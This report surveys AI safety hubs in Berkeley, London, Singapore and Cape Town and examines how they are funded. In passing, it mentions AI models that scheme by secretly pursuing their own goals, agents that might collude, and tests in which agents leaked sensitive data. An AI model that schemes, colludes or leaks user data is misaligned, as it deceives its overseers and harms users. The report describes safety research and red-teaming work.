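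FAR.AI's office has simpler terms than Constellation. According to FAR.AI's *Programs*, individuals and organisations can apply if they are committed to "trustworthy & secure AI". Visitors can stay free for up to four weeks, and longer memberships are priced to cover the office's running costs. Members get an adjustable desk with a large monitor, lunch and dinner every day, and rooms that range from a one-person phone booth to an event space for 50. FAR.AI also holds regular seminars, workshops and social gatherings.

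Someone new to Berkeley can work out how to get a month at FAR Labs more easily than at Constellation. FAR.AI doesn't give the number of members or explain how it chooses between applicants. Its stated aim is to speed up progress towards safe AI by bringing different organisations together, but it doesn't credit the office with any particular paper or new organisation.

Mox, the shared office and incubator in San Francisco, is closer to OpenAI and Anthropic than either of the Berkeley hubs.

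### LISA in London

LISA opened in September 2023 with a founding team of six, four of them from MATS. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith directed MATS, and Mike Brozowski and Joe Murray had worked on its London programme. Smith had also worked in operations at Lightcone Infrastructure. In their founding post, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues argued that many strong researchers finish a programme like MATS and then struggle to find a job in AI safety because there are few openings. Those who continued alone would lack colleagues, a reputation, and a legal structure through which to receive grants. LISA aimed to keep such people in the field.

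LISA's tenants had a formal role in admissions. According to an early funding proposal, two LISA directors decided on applications together with an advisory board of the heads of member organisations. They looked at fit with LISA's mission, research ability and "cultural fit". For a permanent desk, they usually expected good past research or a convincing reference, and might ask MATS mentors, doctoral supervisors or employers. The heads of organisations know the field and have to share an office with whomever they admit. But an applicant with no connection to MATS or an existing tenant has fewer people to vouch for them, and someone starting a rival to a tenant would need that tenant's goodwill. By early 2025 the chief executive was to coordinate admissions, according to LISA's advertisement for the post.

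LISA has cut its kinds of membership from four to two. In May 2024 LISA offered affiliate, visiting, resident and organisation membership. By December 2025, LISA's *Membership overview* gave only two:

- Visiting members are individuals. They can use the communal areas, join the Slack workspace and reserve a desk, and the overview mentions people who mainly work somewhere else and come in occasionally.
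- Organisation members can reserve fixed desks or hot desks for their staff, rent a private office if one is free, and run events or whole training programmes in the building.

LISA no longer has an obvious membership category for independent researchers who want to come in every day, though its mission still puts individual researchers first. In practice, visiting members may well come in daily. LISA can withdraw anyone's membership at its complete discretion, including that of an individual tenant employee or programme participant.

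In LISA's founding post, Fox and colleagues promised residents 24-hour access, desks with monitors, meals, and help with immigration and housing. A few short-term visitors could come for free. Long-term residents paid rates based on their circumstances, and LISA invited anyone who couldn't afford this to get in touch.

The table below compares the tenants that LISA named in its founding post, those it named in early 2025, and those that LASR Labs named in its August 2026 call for applications. The early 2025 column combines the tenants in LISA's advertisement for a chief executive with those in a strategy document it had online that April.

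| Tenant | What it does | Founding post | Early 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Tests AI models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals of their own) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ARENA | Teaches the engineering skills that alignment research needs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LASR Labs | Has small teams write a research paper in 13 weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BlueDot Impact | Runs courses on AI safety | Yes | Yes | Not named |
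| MATS extension | Gives some MATS fellows more months of research | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| PIBBSS | Runs a fellowship for researchers from other sciences | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Leap Labs | Interpretability start-up | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Pivotal | Runs a research fellowship | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Catalyze Impact | Helps people start AI safety organisations | Not named | Yes | Not named |
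| IAPS | Think tank for AI policy | Not named | Not named | Yes |
| Tarbell | Supports journalists who cover AI | Not named | Not named | Yes |

Organisations with a gap in the last column may still be at LISA. LASR Labs listed only examples, and an events calendar that LISA had online in May 2026 showed BlueDot Impact still helping to run hackathons there. The arrivals are more certain. A policy think tank and a journalism organisation now work in a building that Fox and colleagues had described mainly as a place for research, so LISA seems to have broadened.

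In early 2025, people from more than 50 other organisations and universities worked at LISA alongside its tenants. LISA had planned the office for 120 researchers, so a typical outside organisation can't have had more than one or two people there. LISA itself had a full-time staff of five.

Apollo Research is the clearest case of a tenant that has grown. By mid-2026 it had about 35 people in London and elsewhere in Europe. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving the organisation that had handled its legal and financial affairs to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its legal form. Apollo Research (2026) gave rising demand for its safety research and evaluations as a reason, and set up a team to sell products for monitoring AI agents. In October 2025 its *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* advertisement still placed its London office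 in a building shared with LISA. It is unclear how much LISA contributed to Apollo's success, since Apollo might have grown just as fast in an ordinary office.

LISA has been a company since June 2023 and became a registered charity on 14 January 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* entry. Its legal purposes are to advance education in AI safety, including through research, and to protect the public by contributing to the safe development and regulation of AI. A charity in England must serve the public and not just its members, so LISA must be able to justify its selective office as a way to produce research that others can use.

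The trustees include Kidd and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, so the head of one Berkeley hub helps govern the main London hub. Charles Ciumei, a barrister, chairs the board, which gained a sixth member in March 2026, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* page.

Some of LISA's events are for people who don't work there. More than 120 people signed up for a public conversation with Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism. The May 2026 calendar also has a talk on automating research into AI control and a session for people who had just been to an effective altruism conference. Earlier speakers included Stuart Russell of CHAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Newcomers can work with others at a weekend hackathon without applying for membership, and perhaps earn the kind of reference that an application needs.

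At the start, LISA's team said that within two years it hoped to see important research, stronger member organisations, new research agendas, and former residents in influential jobs. The early results it listed were hires by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI safety institute, and five papers by people who mainly worked from LISA. One of them, *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that "B is A".

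The papers are weak evidence of the hub's contribution. All five came out in September or early October 2023, within about five weeks of LISA's opening, so most of the work must have happened before then. They do show that LISA attracted capable researchers early on. LISA also credited residents with helping to develop new research agendas through the MATS extension, such as sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. But MATS supplied the mentors and training, and could reasonably claim the same results.

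Besides running a shared office, LISA initially planned to employ about ten research fellows of its own for a year at a time, and to handle money and legal matters for new organisations. In early 2025 it still described the office as its primary project.

### GovAI's London office and Meridian in Cambridge

GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London in April 2025. The Future of Humanity Institute had closed the year before, so Oxford lost two of its best-known AI safety institutions in about a year.

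GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the new office as a place for visitors as well as staff. GovAI experimented with offering desks to other people, started a visitors' programme and held networking events. It wants the office to be a hub for AI governance, but it doesn't give the number of outsiders who used the desks or explain how it chose them. So far, the office looks more like one employer's premises with room for guests than like LISA. GovAI had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, counting those on visiting appointments, and two groups of fellows spent three months each in London that year. (The annual report gives the total number of fellows in 2025, including a group in Washington, as 74 in one place and 81 in another.)

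GovAI's most distinctive contribution is its events. In July 2025, researchers presented work on whether AI could help people make biological weapons and how to grade tests for that. In September, GovAI and the British Foreign Policy Group invited 10 to 15 experts to a private discussion of whether Britain could help the United States and China cooperate on AI. The November event covered the two years since the first AI safety summit. The speakers included Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, and Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. Researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic also took part. For someone who wants to influence policy, attending an event like this may be more useful than having a permanent desk.

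Olivia Benoit, who now works with the founders of new organisations at Constellation in Berkeley, was previously executive director of Meridian, the shared office in Cambridge. Before that, she directed the programme of the ERA Fellowship, another route into AI safety research. Henry Sleight, who was on LISA's first advisory board, has also joined Constellation. They are only two people, but both had experience of running things in England, where fewer people have done so.

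### Companies, government and universities nearby

The Bay Area has the advantage in contact with AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Constellation's staff help run research fellowships for both, as well as its own Astra Fellowship. In their founding post, Fox and colleagues pointed out that London was the only other city with offices of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A branch office gives researchers people to talk to, but decisions about a model may be made in California. Google DeepMind is the exception because its headquarters are in London.

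London is much better placed than Berkeley for contact with government. Fox and colleagues say that researchers and policymakers in London are within 30 minutes of one another, and the UK AI Security Institute is in the same city as LISA and GovAI. Of the nine supervisors LASR Labs named from its current and previous groups, three worked at the institute and another three had a post at Google DeepMind. Berkeley has no comparable government body nearby, and Washington is on the other side of the country, so Constellation has to persuade officials to make the trip.

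But London is close to the British government, not the American one. *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) announced a San Francisco office with three people, which Apollo hoped to expand to more than ten by the end of the year. Apollo was also about to open an office in Washington, because the US government had become much more interested in its work, and it kept hiring in London. Apollo's choice of locations is probably better evidence than a hub's own publicity, because Apollo has to pay for its offices. A small organisation can benefit a lot from being in London, but once it works closely with American companies and officials, it may want people near them as well.

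The regions are more evenly matched for universities. Constellation and FAR Labs are in the same town as the University of California, Berkeley, and CHAI. London has Imperial College, and Oxford and Cambridge are each about an hour away by train. In its first months, LISA had researchers affiliated with all three, as well as Edinburgh and Mila in Montreal. These researchers presumably had desks at their universities, so hubs can be useful to some academics too, perhaps because few of their university colleagues work on AI safety.

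London's distance from Berkeley may be useful. Fox and colleagues hoped to attract people who couldn't or wouldn't move to California because of visas, partners, family or culture. Many alignment researchers Habryka knew in Berkeley also told him that they thought better after leaving the city or getting some distance from the core of the community, though he didn't know whether their work had improved.

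## What are the hubs in Singapore and Cape Town for?

The Singapore AI Safety Hub tries to connect Chinese and Western researchers, and gives people who work on AI safety in the city a place to meet. Cape Town has two organisations with different aims. AI Safety South Africa trains people to do the kind of research that people in Berkeley and London already do. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, at the University of Cape Town, aims to study harms that its leaders think the field has neglected in African countries.

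### The Singapore AI Safety Hub

The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) began as a space for coworking, events and community. At its launch party, which 112 people attended, five members were due to give short talks about their work:

- James Chua of Truthful AI, on developing and governing AI that doesn't lie.
- Siao Si Looi of FAR.AI, on research that is too expensive for universities but not ready for a company to sell.
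- Clement Neo of Apart Research, on interpretability and hackathons.
- Robin Staes-Polet of The Future Society, on governance.
- Nicholas Chen of PlethorAI, on the security of AI agents, systems that can act on their own.

People connected with FAR.AI, Apart Research and The Future Society also worked from Trajectory Labs in Toronto. SASH probably served remote workers in the same way at first.

SASH existed by April 2025 and had a coworking space by that September. Its launch party was at 22 Cross Street, the same address as Lorong AI, a coworking hub for AI practitioners of all kinds. Lorong AI's calendar also listed a SASH reading group on research into the inner workings of Claude. SASH may therefore have started as a few desks in or near a much larger AI office.

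Its founder, Miro Plueckebaum, had worked on both sides of the divide that SASH hopes to bridge. According to *Miro PLUECKEBAUM* (2025), his participant profile from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), he had managed products for ByteDance in Singapore and Beijing and for Conjecture, a London AI company. In 2025 he divided his time between SASH and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford.

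SASH soon wanted to do more than run an office. In its September 2025 *Executive Director* advertisement, it sought someone to start a residency for leading AI safety researchers, advise governments, and persuade existing training organisations to bring their programmes to Singapore. It listed the coworking space under "additional responsibilities", along with expenses and paperwork. By August 2026, SASH was calling itself a research and field-building organisation "at the intersection of East and West" in *AI Safety Social* (2026). It held the social with FAR.AI and Lorong AI, and 95 people signed up.

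The clearest attempt to act on the new description is a three-month research fellowship that was due to end on 4 December 2026. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* named mentors from Tsinghua and Fudan universities and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, as well as from Oxford, FAR.AI and the National University of Singapore (NUS). A fellow could meet senior people from both China and the West. It is too early to judge the research, and the list of mentors doesn't show whether a Chinese and a Western mentor supervised the same project.

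### Why researchers might need neutral ground

The idea of Singapore as a bridge between East and West is older than SASH. *AI risk hub in Singapore*, a forum post from no later than 2024, argued that both China and the United States respected the city's government, that thousands of Chinese officials visited to learn from it, and that it had brought East and West together before. It also mentioned an educated, English-speaking population and a lower cost of living than London's. Of these advantages, only the diplomatic ones would be hard to find in a city like Toronto.

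Sun, in *AI Governance Exchange (focus on China, AI safety), Seed Funding*, gave a more practical reason for choosing Singapore. Many Chinese and American AI researchers couldn't travel directly between the two countries, but in April 2025 they could meet in Singapore at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and at an alignment workshop held around the same time. Sun wanted to register a small nonprofit there because it would be independent of both governments and could do work that Chinese organisations would find too sensitive. She sought $20,000 and raised $12,365.

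Singapore's leaders have long promoted this independence. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, describes a foreign policy of consistently not choosing sides between Washington and Beijing. But Potkin, Kok and Fu reported for Reuters in April 2026 that companies increasingly saw Singapore as a place to keep both powers at a distance, rather than as a bridge between them. Chinese start-ups hoped to operate beyond their government's reach, while American firms wanted to hire foreigners without facing stricter visa rules. If researchers come for similar reasons, Chinese and American teams could work near each other but rarely speak.

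Moving to Singapore may also provide less independence than Sun hoped. In 2026 China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Chinese threat to Singapore* treats this as a serious blow to the city's balancing strategy. A safety researcher is much less valuable to a government than a company like Manus, but a researcher with family or a future career in China would still have to consider what the authorities there would accept.

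The Singapore government's recent AI safety agreements lean towards American companies. CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* describes an October 2026 agreement with Anthropic, which covers model evaluation and incident response among other subjects, and a June agreement with Microsoft on safety and security. CNA mentions no equivalent with a Chinese developer. The government does work with Chinese companies on other AI projects. ByteDance's BytePlus joined Microsoft Singapore and others in a consortium to find uses for a Southeast Asian language model, according to PR Newswire's *Singapore's MERaLiON, Southeast Asia's empathetic Large Language Model, Breaks New Ground* (2025).

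FAR.AI's new office fits the same pattern. It is the organisation's first outside the United States, and FAR.AI calls it an "Asia Center of Excellence". In *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore*, it named three main local partners:

- The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency behind much of Singapore's AI safety policy, is working with FAR.AI to test how persuasive chatbots are and what this could mean for vulnerable users.
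- The Cyber Security Agency worked with FAR.AI on a discussion paper about securing AI agents, which they presented in 2025.
- NUS has research ties with FAR.AI through Mohan Kankanhalli, a professor there.

These partnerships give FAR.AI useful access to officials that it would struggle to get from Berkeley. But the announcement includes no Chinese partner. Judging by what FAR.AI has announced so far, the office links Singapore with an American research organisation, which is a smaller achievement than linking China with the West.

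Concordia AI and the Safe AI Forum do more to connect the two sides. Both specialise in contact between China and the rest of the world on AI safety. At its event *AI Governance in Singapore*, which SASH supported, Concordia planned to present a report on AI safety in the city. The panel included Concordia's head Brian Tse, an IMDA official and an NUS professor. Concordia and the Safe AI Forum also helped with a pair of conferences on research priorities, the best test so far of whether China and the West can work together in Singapore.

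### Who took part in the Singapore Consensus

Singapore held its first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety on 26 April 2025 and the second on 18 and 19 May 2026. Each had more than 100 participants. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the research priorities from the first exchange, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists those from the second.

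The table below compares the people named in the two documents.

| | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Planning or steering committee members from Chinese institutions | 2 of 8 | 5 of 14 |
| All named contributors from Chinese institutions | 15 | 22 |
| Chinese companies with a contributor | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| US federal agencies with a contributor | None | None |

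The headcounts include Concordia AI staff. They group people by employer, not by nationality or place of residence, so someone counted under ByteDance might well live in Singapore.

On this evidence, Singapore can bring Chinese and Western researchers into the same process, and did so more successfully the second time. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each had a contributor in both years. The Chinese contributors were nearly all academics in 2025, but in 2026 they included people from some of China's largest technology companies. DeepSeek, probably the Chinese developer best known abroad, doesn't appear in either list.

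Governments were less evenly represented. Contributors in 2026 included two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under a Chinese ministry, and staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean government AI safety institutes. No American federal official appears among the contributors in either year, so the meetings connected China with American companies and academics but not with the American government.

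Only five of the 15 Chinese participants from 2025 took part again in 2026, and two of those five work for Concordia. Inviting new people spreads contacts more widely, but researchers who meet once at a two-day conference are less likely to start a project together than those who see each other every year. A permanent hub could give researchers a reason to come back.

Concordia, a Chinese organisation, had a much larger role in 2026 than in 2025, and helped to write the document as well as comment on it. In 2025 two of its staff were among the ordinary contributors. In 2026 Tse sat on the steering committee, his colleague Oskar Galeev was one of three lead writers, and two more of its staff worked in the secretariat.

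SASH contributed people and a venue for discussion. It had one person on the 2025 list and four on the 2026 list, counting Neo, whose affiliation by then was "Neo Research (SASH)". SASH also helped gather people for Concordia AI's workshop *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, held with the Safe AI Forum and IMDA's support, to consider what had changed since 2025 and what the next version should emphasise. Participants didn't need to know the original document, and 38 people signed up. A local researcher with no international reputation could at least make a case to people close to the next draft.

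### What the participants agreed, and what followed

The 2025 document divides technical AI safety research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, developing systems people can trust, and controlling systems after their release. The 2026 version adds a fourth area, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because the past year's incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. It also has a new companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

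The most important idea for relations between China and the West is "areas of mutual interest", meaning research topics on which competitors can cooperate without giving much away. Both documents compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about aviation safety. Possible areas include thresholds for unacceptable risk, ways of evaluating dangerous capabilities, and tools for checking whether another party is keeping its promises. The 2026 Consensus mentions mechanisms built into computer hardware that could let companies, or even states, prove compliance without revealing secrets.

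The participants also agreed on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, though the subject could have divided them. The 2026 document says these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones and links them to many cases of misuse. It also recognises their benefits for research, and calls for work on better testing and on safeguards that are harder to remove. A Chinese developer such as Alibaba, which releases open-weight models, can agree to that without giving up its strategy.

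This kind of agreement was fairly easy to reach. Both documents exclude AI policy, so nobody had to take a position on export controls or on which country should slow down first. Contributors gave their own views and didn't commit their employers to anything. The drafting method also favoured common ground. In 2025 the committee's first draft combined existing research agendas from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI safety institute and the American standards agency, NIST. It also drew on individual researchers' work, but the starting point was largely Western, even if the people who revised it were not.

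In *Strengthening global AI safety*, IMDA officials wrote that the 2025 document was mainly meant to give people in different countries a practical research agenda to share. That leaves open who would do the research. The most direct results have been meetings. The organisers presented the document to ministers at a roundtable the following month, according to PR Newswire's *Asia Tech x Singapore 2025 Recap* (2025), and held a second conference a year later. In September 2026, Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister of state, made a similar case for common ground on evaluation and incident reporting at a forum about China, according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026).

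Singapore's government AI safety institute has done joint technical work with partners in other countries. Its web page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists an experiment with its South Korean equivalent. The two institutes gave AI agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service and office work, and checked whether they leaked sensitive data. Some agents mishandled data while completing a task correctly, so checking only the final result would have missed the problem. In a second project, participants from 14 countries in Asia and the Pacific tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages. They found that the protections worked inconsistently and were inadequate in some languages.

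Both projects fit the agreed priorities, though the institutes might have done them anyway. A month after the first conference, Singapore's institute also signed a statement of cooperation with France's. There is no clear sign yet that the meetings have led Chinese and American institutions to produce a paper or test together. SASH's fellowship comes closest, since it could lead to papers with mentors from both sides.

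Singapore also hasn't replaced a hub inside China. In *Dorms for AI Safety*, a writer who lives between London and Beijing listed "maybe Singapore" among the influential centres, but still thought the lack of a central one in China was a serious loss. Singapore can host the few Chinese researchers who have a reason and permission to travel, but a student in Beijing who is curious about AI safety needs something closer to home.

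### Two organisations in Cape Town

AI Safety South Africa very probably runs the office that the AISafety.com directory lists as AI Safety Cape Town. It belongs to the same network as many of the hubs described above. Its partners include Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS), which was a tenant of LISA in London. Its research programme had mentors from universities and AI companies abroad.

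The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025 as one of 13 research labs in an international development programme, with Canadian and British public money. It looks more like a university research and teaching programme than a shared workplace. It offers collaborations, courses and computing resources to outsiders, but doesn't advertise desks for other organisations.

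The two hubs also define AI safety differently. In the University of Cape Town's *UCT launches African Hub to lead AI safety and governance debates* (2025), Jonathan Shock, interim director of the university's AI Initiative, said that much of the field had concentrated on existential risks. He considered these important, but thought researchers had given far less attention to election disinformation, surveillance and the effects of AI on African jobs. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security also focuses particularly on women and girls, who are often the targets of fake images and other AI-generated abuse.

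Shock also had a technical argument for working in Africa. AI systems developed elsewhere often perform badly there because their training data doesn't reflect the variety of African languages and conditions. He hoped that a tool that copes with this variety might also be more reliable in other parts of the world, but he gave no example. If he is right, research on African problems could produce methods that a company in San Francisco would want.

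Most of the programme the African Hub described in its published information was still planned. It intended to offer university courses on AI safety, workshops on testing models for weaknesses, lessons in AI diplomacy for policymakers, and quarterly hackathons. It also listed research places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. That would be a sizeable group for a new field at one university, but most would be beginners, and they will need supervisors.

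### The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship

AI Safety South Africa's most visible research project so far is the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which finished in April 2026. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people, and how they might help people cooperate. It matters more as companies release agents that deal with other agents, because two agents that are each harmless alone might still collude or get stuck in a conflict that neither user wanted.

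According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, AI Safety South Africa led the project, and the foundation contributed money and oversaw the research. The other partners were Principles of Intelligence and the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative.

AI Safety South Africa adapted the method of the PIBBSS fellowship for researchers from other sciences. The three-month Cape Town version opened with a retreat, continued with weeks of mentored research, and ended with public presentations. Research managers in Cape Town helped fellows keep their projects on track and advised them on their careers. A hub with few senior researchers can run a serious programme this way, because local staff can provide daily support while the specialists remain in Pittsburgh or Tübingen.

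The Cape Town fellowship had room for only about one in 100 applicants, so roughly 1,000 people must have applied for its ten places. The fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. Cape Town can evidently attract researchers from far away, although some of them might have gone wherever the fellowship was held.

More than 80 guests came to the closing event at the University of Cape Town. The Cooperative AI Foundation described three of the projects:

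- Oscar Duys and Joseph Low built Habermolt, a tool for exploring whether AI agents can find out what people think and represent them faithfully in a discussion with other agents.
- Omer Abead developed a framework for testing whether agents can judge when it is appropriate to share private information with other agents.
- Akash Kundu studied how agents might come to cooperate because they know that they are similar. If another agent is likely to reason as you do, you have some reason to expect it to cooperate when you do.

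A tool, a test and a piece of theory, all presented at a showcase, are reasonable outputs for three months, but it is too soon to know whether other researchers will use them. The foundation published the fellows' posters. Leo Hyams, who runs AI Safety South Africa, said the fellowship had "proved that we run world-class programmes from Cape Town". The number of applicants and the quality of the mentors partly support his claim, but he was describing his own programme within weeks of its end.

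Abead's project, like the Singaporean and South Korean experiment on data leaks, is about whether an agent can do its job without revealing what it shouldn't. Nothing suggests that one led to the other, and people in many places were worrying about agents and privacy by then.

### Who chooses the research questions

Chinasa Okolo, founder of the organisation Technecultura, said at the African Hub's launch that mainstream AI safety has followed Western approaches that often leave out how people in the Global South live. An international safety programme that doesn't deliberately include African perspectives can therefore repeat the exclusion it claims to address. Okolo wanted tests of AI models in many languages, investment in computing and other infrastructure in African regions, and a role for the public in governing AI. She also thought the summits in Bletchley, Seoul and Paris had done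 too little to include people from outside the richest countries.

The evidence supports part of Okolo's criticism. Neither Singapore Consensus names a contributor from AI Safety South Africa or the University of Cape Town, and the Singaporean tests in regional languages found the kind of weakness she was worried about. But the 2026 Consensus calls for safety tests in many languages, and it gives election and labour questions less room partly because it excludes policy research. Someone who thinks that advanced AI could kill everyone would also reply that Africans have as much at stake in preventing that as anyone else. Okolo's point still applies to how researchers try to prevent it, because a safeguard that works only in English protects fewer people in Lagos than in London.

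The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship largely followed an agenda from abroad. Its subject was the Cooperative AI Foundation's field, its method came from PIBBSS, and all eight mentors the foundation named worked at institutions outside Africa. Only two of the fellows' eight home countries are African. None of the three projects described above is specifically about African conditions, so a fellow could have done any of them in London.

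There are good reasons for this. A new hub has to earn a reputation, and researchers who have worked with a mentor from Google DeepMind or MIT will be better able to pursue their own questions later. In addition to providing space, AI Safety South Africa led the project and managed the research. South African researchers also shouldn't be expected to study only local problems, since researchers in Berkeley aren't.

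There is more reason to think the African Hub chose its own questions. Its stated mission is to develop safety methods for African conditions and help shape international policy, rather than just respond to frameworks from elsewhere. But it works within a foreign-funded development programme, and much of what it promised in 2025 was training. Published research on, say, election disinformation in several African languages would be much stronger evidence than its mission statement that it sets its own agenda.

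Singapore also combines international ties with local aims, but in a different way. SASH started with members from international organisations, planned to import training programmes, and held an early meetup with BlueDot Impact, another organisation with a place at LISA. But IMDA wanted the work on chatbot persuasion to inform its own policy, and Singapore's institute concentrates on regional languages because people in Southeast Asia use them. In both cases, a local public body had a question and could find researchers to work on it. AI Safety South Africa doesn't seem to have a comparable government partner yet.

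Two smaller signs suggest that local agendas could develop. Neo represented Apart Research at SASH's launch but Neo Research at the 2026 conference, so he seems to have started his own organisation at the hub. In Cape Town, the university's AI Initiative leads the African Hub and was a partner in the fellowship. Its students could learn to test AI agents through the fellowship and apply the same methods to African languages or elections at the African Hub.

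## Who pays for the hubs, and on what terms?

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has paid for most of the hubs whose funding is public. Smaller philanthropic funds, fees and governments cover some of the rest. Hub staff help with AI companies' fellowships, but no company appears to have announced a grant for a hub's running costs.

### Core grants from Coefficient Giving

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field's donors, counts 226 public grants from Coefficient in 2025, worth about $400 million. The 11 funders it covers gave roughly $550 million that year, nearly three-quarters of it from Coefficient. Many of these figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gave it through another.

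The table below shows published grants to hubs. The last row comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, and Open Philanthropy made all the other grants. Dollar amounts in brackets are the funder's conversions.

| Hub | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | June 2023 | $3,000,000 | Berkeley office |
| Constellation | April 2024 | $3,200,000 | General support |
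| Constellation | June 2024 | $16,750,000 | Programmes and related running costs (two grants) |
| LISA | November 2023 | $237,000 | General support |
| LISA | By May 2024 | £640,000 ($821,248) | London office, for two years |
| LISA | July 2024 | £563,600 ($739,105) | General support |
| LISA | March 2025 | £1,268,000 ($1,647,005) | General support |
| Trajectory Labs | Not stated | CAD 359,100 ($250,087) | Office space and events in Toronto |
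| Singapore AI Safety Hub | 2025 | $336,000 | General support |

The grants add up to about $27 million. Constellation received 85% of that, and Open Philanthropy provided all but $336,000.

The grants can be safely added up only if none appears twice. Open Philanthropy made the two early LISA grants, which look the most likely to be duplicates, for different purposes and under separate programmes. The $237,000 came from its programme on AI risk, and the £640,000 from one for strengthening the wider field. Constellation's three entries also have different purposes, and Open Philanthropy described the $3.2 million as following its support of June 2023, so it wasn't the same money listed again.

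Some funding could still be counted twice. Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, lists many of the same grants on its own website. And when Constellation became independent of Redwood Research, Redwood gave it a $250,000 grant and $429,955 of office improvements, according to a tax filing reproduced by Siviq, a website with data on American nonprofits. That money had already entered the field, so it doesn't belong in the total.

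The total is probably too low because it leaves out the grants for Toronto's first office and the Zurich coworking space, as well as anything Coefficient has given these hubs since March 2025. Constellation has kept growing, so it has presumably received more money since 2024.

Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc*, which draws on tax filings, puts Constellation's revenue at $6 million in 2023 and $12.6 million in 2024. The total of $18.6 million is less than the $22.95 million Open Philanthropy had awarded by the middle of 2024. Some of the June 2023 grant may have gone to Redwood, which ran the office at the time, and Open Philanthropy may have spread the largest grants over several years. Open Philanthropy could still have supplied nearly all of Constellation's income in those two years. Lucido Data also lists Constellation's expenses as zero, which can't be right, so its revenue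 figures may be unreliable too.

### What Coefficient can ask for

Open Philanthropy published a purpose for each grant, but no list of topics that researchers at the hub should study. Some purposes leave the hub more freedom than others. A hub can spend general support on rent, salaries or a new programme, but it has to spend an office grant on an office. Constellation's largest grants fall in between, since they cover research and alignment workshops among other activities.

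Every hub has to think about renewal. LISA's £640,000 grant is the only one in the table with a published length. LISA received general support every eight months, in November 2023, July 2024 and March 2025. Even if it never had to ask permission for anything, its directors must have known for much of that period that they would soon need the same funder again.

Universities can get longer-term funding. In the same month as LISA's last grant in the table, Open Philanthropy gave the University of Oxford about £4.25 million over four years for a technical programme within the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*. The money supports postgraduates, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. A doctoral student needs several years of secure funding, whereas a shared office can in principle close when its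 lease ends. But hubs also have to sign leases and hire people, and a hub with eight months' funding can't offer a researcher a two-year residency.

Some of Coefficient's influence may come through its staff. They have worked from Constellation's office, where they could hear about projects long before anyone wrote a report. Lucido Data lists an unpaid Eli Rose alongside the highest-paid staff in Constellation's filings for 2023 and 2024. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* names an Eli Rose as programme director of the team that funds field-building. Neither document confirms that this is the same person. If it is, and the role at Constellation was a board seat, the funder had more influence over Constellation than any grant condition would give it.

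Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research but also accepts applications, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from CSDE, a research centre at the University of Washington, advertised a call with no fixed deadline that covers fellowships, residencies and visitor programmes for people at any career stage.

### Smaller philanthropic funds

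The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2025, twelve recommenders each estimated how much good additional money would do for each applicant as its grant grew. Tallinn decided how much to defer to each recommender. Software used these numbers to simulate many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn could then adjust the result. The fund recommended about $34.3 million in grants in that round, well above the $10–20 million it had expected.

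The Singapore AI Safety Hub's $336,000 was about 1% of this. The hub received the money via Impact Academy through fiscal sponsorship, which lets a small project take grants without having its own charity. The ILINA Program, one of AI Safety South Africa's partners in Africa, got slightly more, at $369,000.

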